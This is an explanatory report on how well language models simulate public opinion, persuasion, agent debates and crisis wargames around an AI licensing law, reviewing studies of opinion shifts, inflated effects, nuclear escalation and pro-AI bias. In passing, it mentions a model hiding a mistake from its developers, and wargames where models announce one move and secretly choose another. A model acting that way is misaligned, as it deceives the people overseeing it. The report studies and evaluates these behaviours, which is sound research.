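Wali and Tayyab needed a case where researchers had measured how real people's views shifted after an event, so they used deliberative polling. Organizers of these polls survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issues, and then repeat the survey. America in One Room did this in 2019 with 526 registered US voters. The briefings covered immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy.

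For each voter, Wali and Tayyab wrote a persona from 13 facts, including party, age, race, income and state. They asked the model to answer the survey's questions on a scale from 0 to 10, first without the briefing and then with the briefing text at the top of the prompt. Like the voters, the model didn't see its earlier answers. The full test used 72 questions, 47 of them about policy. Five asked about supporters of the opposing party, for example whether "those people" "just don't know enough". A higher average on these five is supposed to mean more hostility.

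| Questions about the opposing party | Shift | Ratio to people's shift | Signed error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −2.4 | +0.71 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 6.5 | −1.15 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 5.0 | −0.83 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 6.8 | −1.21 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | −0.1 | +0.23 | Rigidity |

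The real voters became slightly less hostile to the other side, but GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. The voters simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama became less hostile, but their change was five to seven times too large. Those simulated by DeepSeek V3 barely changed, and its error was the smallest of the five models. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.21, smaller than that of any model.

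The directions in this table are more reliable than the ratios. Four of the five statements are insults, but the fifth says the other side's supporters "have good reasons", so agreeing with it shows less hostility. The published averages include it without reversing its sign. People moved by +1.01 on that statement, which cancels about half of their softening on the other four. Reversing the sign changes the average shift to −0.62 for people, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from people, but Gemini's shift drops from 6.5 times the human shift to about 2.1 times. The ratios for Claude and Llama would probably shrink too, since the correction nearly triples the human shift.

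The vague phrase "those people" also seems to matter. When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party in the question and left out independents, Gemini's shift was only −0.34, close to the published human figure, while GPT-5.1's was +0.24. When they asked about the persona's own party instead, Gemini's simulated voters became more critical of it (+0.42) and GPT-5.1's became much less critical (−1.09). Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models rely on stereotypes of partisans instead of working through the briefing. They call this "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model defers to its own picture of the persona. That may be right, but Gemini's results also fit the simpler explanation that much of its overshoot came from the ambiguity of "those people".

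In another test, they replaced the policy briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both shifted by −0.75. Wali and Tayyab infer that political content causes the two models to diverge, since the difference disappeared without it. But these unrelated articles also made simulated voters much less hostile to their opponents, so part of any before-and-after shift must come from adding text to the prompt, whatever its subject. Subtracting that part leaves +1.25 for GPT-5.1 and −0.61 for Gemini as the effect of the political content. Anyone who simulates the reaction to an AI law should run the same control, using an unrelated article about as long as the news story.

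The comparison between people and models is inexact because the voters also talked in moderated groups and heard competing experts, while the models only read the briefing. Nobody knows how much reading alone would have changed the voters' views. Wali and Tayyab ran Claude, Llama and DeepSeek on only 100 personas and 20 questions. The models also had to reply immediately with a number, with GPT-5.1's reasoning switched off. Letting Gemini reason first stopped it from shifting in the wrong direction on individual statements, but its average overshoot was still 5.7 times the human shift by the published measure.

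None of the 72 questions concerned AI, and the human data are from 2019. If the parties have not taken sides on an AI law, the results for the 47 policy questions are more relevant than those for the five about opponents. GPT-5.1 did better on the policy questions, but its answers still moved in the opposite direction to people's on 12 of them, or about one in four. An analyst who has only one question to ask therefore runs a high risk of predicting the wrong direction.

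The policy questions also show that an average can hide large changes in individual answers. Between the two surveys, 48% of the human answers on policy changed by at least two points in either direction, compared with 8% of GPT-5.1's. Some of the human change is probably due to people not always giving the same answer twice. Even so, a simulation in which almost nobody's answers change much will miss the people who suddenly become furious about an AI law, and those people may organize the opposition to it.

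### Predicting the effect of a message

One deliberative poll provides little evidence for judging models, but researchers have also published many survey experiments. In these experiments, they randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group a different text, and compare the answers. The difference between the groups' answers is the treatment effect. To simulate a survey experiment, an analyst gives the model the same texts with many different personas and compares the answers in the same way.

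*Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the largest test, found a correlation of 0.85 between the effects that GPT-4 predicted and the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and covers 70 US experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 predicted the effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did, but it systematically overestimated their size, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economics and finance researcher at Queensland University of Technology.

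A correlation can be high even when every prediction is too big. Suppose three messages in favor of the licensing law would really raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is 1, and the ministry would correctly choose the third message. But if support starts at 45%, the simulation predicts that this message would produce a 53% majority, when support would really reach only 49%. Simulated effects are therefore more useful for choosing between messages than for deciding whether a campaign is worth running.

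A test on psychology experiments also found inflated effects. *Can AI replace human subjects?* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects from 154 published experiments but only 47% of the interaction effects, in which a treatment works differently under different conditions. An argument about AI that persuades parents more than other adults would be an interaction effect. Only 19% of the confidence intervals from the simulated experiments contained the original effect size, and most of the simulated effects were larger than the originals. Where the original study had found no significant effect, the simulation found one 72% of the time, so a ministry testing a press release this way could easily conclude that it worked when it had no effect.

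The narrower spread of simulated responses may explain some of this inflation. Psychologists often report an effect as a fraction of the standard deviation to compare studies that use different scales. Suppose a message moves the average by 0.2 points among both real and simulated people, but the standard deviation is 1.3 among the real people and 0.6 in the simulation. The reported effect would be 0.15 for the real people and 0.33 for the simulation, about twice as large. An analyst can check for this by also comparing the shifts in the original units.

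Small effects create the opposite problem, because a simulation can match them without reacting to anything. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines 58 comparisons, from an archive of 70 experiments, in which GPT-4's effect was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human one and so counted as a match. A guess of no effect would also have matched in 42 of them, leaving 16 in which only GPT-4 did. A simulation that did not respond to the treatments would be expected to produce only about 1.6 such cases, so GPT-4 did predict some real reactions, though far fewer than 58. Analysts should check how often a guess of no effect would match before giving a model credit for its matches.

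Models have also had some success predicting the results of field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life rather than how they answer surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but the models did worse on complex social issues. An AI law is likely to be such an issue, and much of the reaction to it will be behavior, such as companies applying for licenses or users switching to an unlicensed product.

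Ranking short written messages about an AI law is the use in this section closest to what researchers have tested, since most of the evidence comes from Americans who read a text and answered questions about it. The results are less informative about a real campaign, because everyone in a survey experiment sees the message, while most of the public would never see a ministry's press release. A simulation that puts the release into every prompt will overstate its effect on the country even if it predicts the effect on readers perfectly.

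### When simulated people talk to each other

People often hear about a new law from friends, colleagues and strangers online, so some simulations let synthetic respondents discuss it. These discussions can be another source of error. In 2024, Taubenfeld and colleagues reported in *Systematic biases in LLM simulations of debates* that agents playing partisans drifted toward the model's own view, which an observer could mistake for persuasion.

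*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) presents a way to separate the effects of interaction from those of bias. The researchers had two agents discuss a statement for five rounds, each starting from an assigned opinion between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement). After every round, they asked both agents for their opinions and kept the question out of the agents' memory, so that asking couldn't affect the discussion. They used six models and 12 topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi, and one of the statements was "Artificial intelligence is dangerous".

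Their model splits an agent's expected shift in each round into four pulls. If *x* is the agent's current opinion and *y* is its partner's, then

shift = *I*(*y* − *x*) + *T*(*m* − *x*) + *A*(2 − *x*) + *F*(*f* − *x*)

The first term is the genuine interaction, which pulls the agent toward its partner's opinion. The second is topic bias, which pulls it toward *m*, the opinion the language model itself tends to give on the subject. The third is agreement bias, which pulls it toward +2, or "strongly agree", whatever the statement says. The fourth is anchoring bias, which applies only to the second speaker and pulls it toward *f*, the first speaker's opening opinion. *I*, *T*, *A* and *F* are the respective strengths of these pulls. Brockers and colleagues estimate them from the discussions and allow them to fade from round to round.

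They also ran every statement in a negated form, such as "Artificial intelligence is not dangerous", to tell topic bias from agreement bias. Negation reverses the direction of the topic bias but not of the agreement bias. Suppose two agents both start neutral on "The AI licensing law should pass". Neither has an opinion to pull the other toward, so the interaction and anchoring terms are zero. If the agents shift by +0.8 on this statement and by −0.4 on "The AI licensing law should not pass", the topic bias is half the difference between the two shifts, (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6 in favor of the law. The agreement bias is half their sum, (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.2. An analyst can run this test in a few minutes, without any human data.

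Brockers and colleagues found that topic bias was the strongest influence in most of the models, followed by interaction. Agreement and anchoring bias were usually weaker and varied a lot between models. The agents typically converged on a shared opinion after one or two rounds, which largely matched the model's answer when asked on its own. Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, as the distance between its agents' opinions stayed mostly the same. Some agents had already abandoned their assigned opinion before the discussion began.

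Convergence can be realistic. Two real people who discuss whether the earth is flat might also end up rejecting the idea, because the arguments against it are better. Brockers and colleagues had no human discussions for comparison, so they can't say how much of the drift is unrealistic. But their other evidence suggests that the model's own bias affects where its agents converge. When they trained one model, Mixtral, further on Telegram messages with a particular view of climate change, its agents converged closer to that view.

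In a simulated town hall on an AI law, strong topic bias would move both supporters and opponents toward the model's own opinion of the law. The ministry could then mistake the result for the consensus the public would reach after a proper debate. With strong agreement bias, the outcome would depend on whether the question asked about passing the law or rejecting it. Anchoring would favor whoever spoke first, so a meeting that opened with the minister could end differently from one that opened with a protester. Changing the question's wording and the speaking order between runs exposes agreement bias and anchoring. To detect topic bias, the analyst can ask the model for its opinion without a persona and check whether the town hall converges on that opinion.

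Adding discussion doesn't reliably make simulated reactions more human. In an exploratory test, Wali and Tayyab showed their simulated voters replies from other participants before asking about the opposing party. GPT-5.1 improved, moving in the wrong direction on one of the five statements instead of four. But Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift, by the published measure. An analyst who had tested only GPT-5.1 would have recommended group discussion as a fix without seeing that it made Gemini's results worse.

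A simulation can get the total shift in opinion right but the timing wrong. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, note that most persuasion studies measure beliefs only before and after a conversation, which hides when they changed. Their system records beliefs repeatedly during a conversation and evaluates simulated people by how closely their beliefs follow the path of real people's. Timing matters in a simulation of the month after an AI law is announced. If the agents settle their opinions in the first exchange, as most of those in Brockers and colleagues' study did, the remaining weeks of simulated debate add little, and the ministry learns nothing about when a reply would still change minds.

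## Checking simulated crises for exaggerated escalation

Unlike an answer to a fixed survey, each move in a simulated crisis changes the situation for everyone else, so one aggressive move early on can turn a dispute into a disaster. Suppose the ministry simulates the three months after it announces its AI licensing law. The simulated companies sue in the first week, the simulated government raids their offices, and by the end protesters are blocking data centers. The ministry needs to know whether real companies and officials would go that far.

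Most of the evidence comes from military games. When models and people have faced the same choices, the models have been more aggressive on some moves and more restrained on others, so the evidence doesn't show that language models always escalate more than people. The rules of the game, the wording of the prompt and the choice of model can each change the result a great deal.

### Scoring a crisis

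Escalation is a move that raises the level of conflict. To measure it, the designer gives every move a severity score before the game starts, then adds up each player's scores turn by turn. This is easiest when players choose from a menu, because software can look up the scores. If players write their own moves, a person or another model first has to categorize each one, and may do so wrongly.

The levels and scores below come from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The third column adds invented examples of how a designer might adapt them to the licensing law.

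| Level | Score | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 | A company accepts an outside audit |
| Status quo | 0 | A company comments on the draft law |
| Posturing | 4 | A company threatens to leave the country |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 | A company sues the regulator |
| Violent escalation | 28 | Protesters set fire to a data center |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 | No equivalent |

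Each score is 2ˣ − 4, where *x* is the level from 1 to 6, so every step up adds twice as much as the one before. A company that threatens to leave, sues the regulator and accepts an audit in the same turn scores 4 + 12 − 2 = 14. The score for the turn is the average over all the players, and tracking it over time shows whether the conflict is growing.

### Games that models play against each other

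In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, one language model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, with GPT-3.5 as game master. Each day, every nation wrote out its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Each game opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Rivera and colleagues ran each opening 10 times with each of five models, all now long out of date.

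Average scores were above zero after the first turn with every model, and no model significantly reduced the conflict over the two weeks. With the calm opening, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.2 to 26.0. Military strength grew with every model and every opening, even though the models could choose to disarm and the game rewarded disarmament with benefits such as political stability. Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual post-training, which used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its moves and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the moves by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one.

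A model's total score rises with the number of moves it makes as well as their severity. With the calm opening, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent moves, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 even though almost 3% of its moves were violent or nuclear. GPT-4 scored higher because it made about three times as many moves, many of them mild posturing. Ranking the two models by total score would wrongly suggest that GPT-4 was more violent, so it helps to report the share of moves at each level alongside the total.

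This experiment had no human players. Rivera and colleagues considered the lack of de-escalation unusual because people tend to be more cautious in other wargames. But people might have escalated in this one too, since even its calm opening scenario gave some nations the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it.

A later tournament at King's College London was far more violent. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both leaders announced a move and then secretly chose their actual move, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

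In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. In 16 games (76%), at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option that one of the game's random accidents turned into all-out war. These accidents could only make a move more severe, so the game's design added to the escalation. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the menu.

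Payne's percentages are shares of games, whereas *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counted single decisions and got much lower figures. It tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios in which a real country had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, though nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%.

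Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first is a rate per choice and the second is a rate per game. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each, counting both players. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47% of games, would include at least one. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per choice, so Payne's players also chose nuclear use more often.

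A statement about how often a model escalates means little without a description of the game, because the same model can go from one extreme to the other. GPT-5.2 was among the models that almost never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. In the game from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), it launched in all 90 of its English runs, including the 30 in which its side was already winning comfortably. Touchent had deliberately made launching the best move. The opponent couldn't retaliate, and Touchent never mentioned civilians in the prompt and told the model that its leaders expected it "to WIN".

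### Models and people in the same game

To find out whether models exaggerate escalation, researchers need people to play the same game as the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts at first, and with 214 experts in 48 teams in the latest version. The teams advised the US president on a standoff between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, they set the rules for firing and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams.

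GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, with no statistically significant difference. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, though 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. The models also responded to changes in the scenario much as people did. Whether China wanted to escalate affected the choices of both, while the weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on either. Only GPT-3.5 reacted to how well the crew was trained, which had no significant effect on the human teams.

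On the actions where they differed, the models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less aggressive in others. All three preferred the rule "Hold fire unless fired upon" more strongly than the experts did, so they were less likely to shoot first. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new AI weapon select targets. Instructions could also backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the briefing, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often.

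Whether a simulation understates or exaggerates aggression can depend on how the designer asks for the decision. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggression as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than people when they stated a team's decision directly. Writing out a discussion between the team members first made both models more aggressive and closer to people, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than people. The discussions were poor, with short speeches and hardly any disagreement. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions. Personas had a large effect in Snow Globe, but the instructions for its hawks mentioned starting a war. A simulated company board might therefore make the same decision whether its members are described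 as cautious lawyers or reckless founders, unless their personas specify what they would do.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students in US university courses. The students had played four exercises, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States, choosing one economic, one security and one political action per round for each country or organization. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The second-round rate is about what random picks would achieve, since each choice had three to six options and picking at random would match 17% to 33% of the time.

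That drop may come partly from the set-up. The students heard the results of the first round before making their second set of choices, whereas under the printed prompt a model has to choose for every country in both rounds in a single answer. It's also unclear how good 54% is, because there is no measure of how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

In this comparison, both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices were in the middle of the models' range. Although the models' actions became harsher, about a third of their explanations mainly argued for stability and de-escalation, and few contained openly adversarial reasoning. An analyst who reads only the explanations could miss the escalation.

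The National Security Institute's Arctic game produced too little escalation. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO attachés for five turns, in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. It blocked an inspection with armed coast guard ships, cut energy exports and staged media footage, but it never made a direct nuclear threat. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this behavior recognizable but too logical and measured for the Kremlin, which they expected to be more volatile and willing to take risks. No human team played Russia for comparison, so they were judging only plausibility. The AI was also more restrained than the people in the institute's earlier Taiwan Strait game.

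### Why models escalate when they do

The best-tested cause is the game's incentives. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which players repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if attacked while doing nothing. Each game ended at the first attack or after 10 rounds.

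| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81% |
| Two players who can send messages, length unknown | 43% |
| Two players who know there are 10 rounds | 100% |

Telling players the number of rounds made war certain, although every version was the same length. The models followed a textbook argument. In the last round there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is the better move. If both sides will attack in round 10, neither has a reason to hold back in round 9, and so on back to the first round. Payne found a similar effect with GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who simulates talks over an AI law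 should avoid telling the players that it is turn 5 of 5, unless the real negotiators would face the same deadline.

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models learn to escalate from writing on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down. None of these studies tested this directly by training one model with this literature and another without it, but Touchent's results are indirect evidence that training text matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to think in, to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. In its Japanese reasoning, it often brought up moral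 duty and human lives. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is a plausible source for this, but several other models launched in nearly every run in any language.

Models may also escalate because stories need events. None of these studies isolated this cause, and the evidence suggests that a need for events doesn't always lead to aggression. After simulating a discussion, the models in Lamparth and colleagues' study chose more actions than people did. ChatGPT, playing Russia, once proposed an Arctic environmental conference hosted by the United Nations. The proposal served no obvious Russian goal, and reviewers thought the model had added it for completeness. A better test would be a scenario based on a quiet period in which the real actors did almost nothing.

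Models can also escalate because the menu leaves out moves that a cautious player would want. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. In the crisis scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all the subjects tested, models proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of them to the answer the model usually gave from the original menu. Of the 12 unmatched alternatives, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. Restrictive menus therefore explain a little of the escalation in this test. Adding peaceful options may not be enough to prevent escalation, since Payne's models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them.

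Simulated leaders also rarely face consequences at home, such as losing an election, running out of money or seeing deaths among their citizens. The National Security Institute's prompt included a penalty that combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest in Russia, and its simulated Russia was restrained. The penalty may explain the restraint, but the institute didn't test this by running the game without it. In Rivera and colleagues' game, the models built up their armies even though disarming improved political stability, so a consequence in the rules may have little effect unless the prompt tells the models to give it weight.

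Differences in post-training are another likely cause. GPT-4-Base was far more violent than the finished GPT-4, though it also followed instructions less reliably and saw less of the game's history. In Chupilkin's basic two-player game, Anthropic's Sonnet never went to war, while the other three models did in 52 of their 60 games. But in Payne's simulations, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. Payne suspects that post-training gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that enough pressure can overcome, but acknowledges that outsiders can't prove this. A model that was peaceful in one exercise therefore needs to be tested again in the next.

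### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that the alarm over these results is premature because users can reduce escalation themselves. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game, with the calm opening, on Mistral 7B, which has had little safety training. They then tried two simple changes. They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

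| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

These results are useful to an official who wants cautious advice. They come from one model and ten runs per setting, but the largest effects are statistically significant. Telling the model to think about de-escalation helped, but the summary of research hardly did, so the model may mostly be following a strong hint about what the user wants.

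Someone who simulates a crisis wants instead to match what people would do. If human players would score 5.0 in this game, the unchanged model has a signed error of +1.4, and the de-escalation prompt changes it to −2.2, a larger error in the other direction. The overly measured Russia in the Arctic game may be an example of such overcorrection, since the penalty in its prompt rewarded caution. Lowering the temperature narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5, which is a problem because the purpose of an exercise is often to find the rare games that go badly wrong. Elbaum and Panter had no human scores, so their experiment can't show which setting is the most realistic.

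### What exercises with people can show

The best available reference for most simulated crises is how people play them, though games differ from real crises. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which people play governments and technology companies racing to build extremely powerful AI. Its facilitators describe 43 games from 2020 to 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Players spied on each other and stole AI models. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments reacted slowly, and agreements were hard to reach and easy to break. When one side was about to win the race, the other often used military force to stop it.

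People produced these games, though an analyst might well have blamed a bias toward drama if a language model had produced them. The rules assume a race, the exercise is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and nobody gets hurt if a player orders an attack. The account relies on the memories of three senior facilitators, so it shows which storylines recurred but gives no rate that could serve as a target for a simulation.

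The total error of a simulation has two parts:

model play − reality = (model play − human play) + (human play − reality)

Suppose a military strike happens in 50% of model-run games and 40% of human-run games, but would happen in only 5% of real AI races. Comparing the model with people would show an error of 10 points, but the full error is 45. For events that have never happened, researchers can measure the gap between model-run and human-run games, but not the gap between human-run games and reality. Even the record of real nuclear crises is weak evidence about the second gap because, as Payne points out, it covers only about 80 years, and the lack of nuclear war in that time may be partly due to luck.

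The choice of human players also matters, because experts, attachés and students may play the same country differently. People, like models, have trouble with personas. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Several human groups give a better reference than one, because the differences between them show how much variation a realistic simulation should have.

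### From military crises to disputes over AI

Findings about game design are the most likely to carry over from war games to simulations of AI policy. A known final turn, accidents that only make things worse, or a prompt that tells players to win could distort a simulated dispute over an AI law as they do a simulated war. The size of a model's bias probably doesn't carry over, because it varies even between closely related subjects. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, Claude was among the least forceful models, but in their scenarios about arms control agreements, it refused to cooperate more often than five of the other seven. A model that passes a test on military escalation could still be uncooperative in simulated talks on an AI treaty.

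Those arms control scenarios are the closest evidence on AI diplomacy, and they show that limited options can hide a model's willingness to cooperate. When models could only cooperate or refuse, GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. When "None of the above" was available, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A simulated AI summit that offers only "sign" and "don't sign" would therefore make governments look more hostile than they would if the models could set conditions. The country's name can also change the result. In the crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, but a designer who assigns "China" or "the United States" to a player in an AI dispute should check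 how much the label alone changes the player's choices.

The closest case for companies is Solopova and colleagues' wildfire exercise, whose players included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a power utility. Models agreed with the students more often in this exercise than in the three geopolitical ones. This is limited encouragement for simulations of how companies respond to an AI accident, because the wildfire exercise had only one round, and agreement fell in the second round of the others. Lamparth and colleagues did simulate an AI accident, the misfiring weapon. The models differed from the experts on several of the responses to it, but showed no clear tendency to be more or less aggressive.

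None of these studies tested lobbying, protest or litigation over AI, and the military scale is a poor fit for such moves. Most people would agree that an airstrike is worse than a threat, but a lawsuit may calm a dispute by moving it into a slow, orderly process. A large peaceful march may be less of an escalation than a quiet threat to move 5,000 jobs abroad. In the invented scores for the licensing law, a lawsuit is three times as severe as such a threat, and a company's lawyers would probably disagree with that ranking. A designer could ask several people who know the field to rank the moves independently, then exclude from the total any move they disagree on.

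Simulating litigation also requires accurate law. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing an international convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. If nobody had noticed, Russia would have gained a legal argument based on a provision that doesn't exist. A simulated AI company could likewise win a case against the regulator by citing a made-up statute, if the game master accepts it.

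Simulated disputes over AI are easier to check than simulated nuclear crises because similar real events are common. Companies lobby against new laws, sue regulators and threaten to withdraw products, and they leave public records when they do. The ministry could count how many companies sued in the first three months after earlier technology laws, and how many threatened to leave and then stayed. It should include the laws that nobody challenged, since a simulation that can't produce an uneventful three months will exaggerate the conflict over most laws.

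## Checking for slants about AI itself, from doom to enthusiasm

How a simulated dispute over an AI law unfolds also depends on how the model portrays AI. If the model overestimates AI's value, the ministry's licensing law will appear to cost the economy too much. If it overestimates the danger, simulated accidents will turn into catastrophes and the law will look overdue. Researchers have found that models' estimates of AI's success are too high when compared with official records. It is plausible that models also push stories about AI toward catastrophe, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

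### Four measurements that people confuse

A study of a model's "views on AI" may measure any of four things.

| Measurement | Example | Bearing on a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated opinion | How excited are you about AI? | Indirect |
| Its predictions about AI | How many people will AI companies hire next year? | Direct, because game masters and forecasters make such predictions |
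| Its estimate of how people feel | How would a 58-year-old nurse in Ohio answer a poll about AI? | Direct, because synthetic respondents give such answers |
| Its own conduct | Will the model hide a mistake from its developers? | Only if an AI system is one of the characters |

A result for one of these is weak evidence about the others. Someone who dislikes AI can still predict correctly that it will make money, and a model that gives a balanced opinion of AI may still overestimate what AI engineers earn. An analyst therefore can't rule out a slant by asking a model what it thinks of AI. The stated opinion does have some indirect influence, since the agents in Brockers and colleagues' discussions tended to drift toward the opinion their model gave when asked on its own.

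### Attitudes to artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge across subjects much as a person can. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) compares how seven models and 337 people answered 39 questions about AGI. The questions covered topics such as excitement, trust, jobs and the risk of AI dominance, and answers ran from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). The models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97, a signed error of +0.80. GPT-4 was the most favorable model at 4.12. Google's Bard was the least favorable at 3.32, but still scored above all three groups of people in the study.

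This is weak evidence about how a model would simulate the public, because the models answered for themselves, without personas. The human respondents came from two university networks in Serbia and an international community of futurists, so they aren't representative of any country's population. The models date from December 2023.

Bojić's account of the project, *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, repeats a student's observation that commercial models seemed more favorable to AGI than open-source ones. The published scores don't support this. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard average 3.74, while Llama 2 and the two Mistral models, which anyone can download, average 3.86. The account acknowledges that the study doesn't prove any company deliberately made its model favorable to AGI.

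### Inflated estimates of AI's success

The strongest evidence of a slant concerns facts a model can get wrong. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments on 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are newer than most of the models in the studies of opinion and escalation.

The first experiment used requests for advice that didn't mention AI, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place (its average position when it appeared was 1.2). It was in nearly every list of fields to study or start a business in, but in only 41% of the investment lists. Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear. It may be a sensible answer to a question about the best options "right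 now".

The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with figures from forms that US employers file when they want to hire foreign workers. Each form gives the job's title and the standard pay for such work. The researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 non-AI jobs of the same occupation, state, industry, year and wage level, then asked the models to estimate each salary. The models overestimated the non-AI salaries by 3.5% on average and the AI salaries by 11.0%. The 3.5% is a general tendency to guess high, so the slant toward AI is the difference, about 7.5 percentage points.

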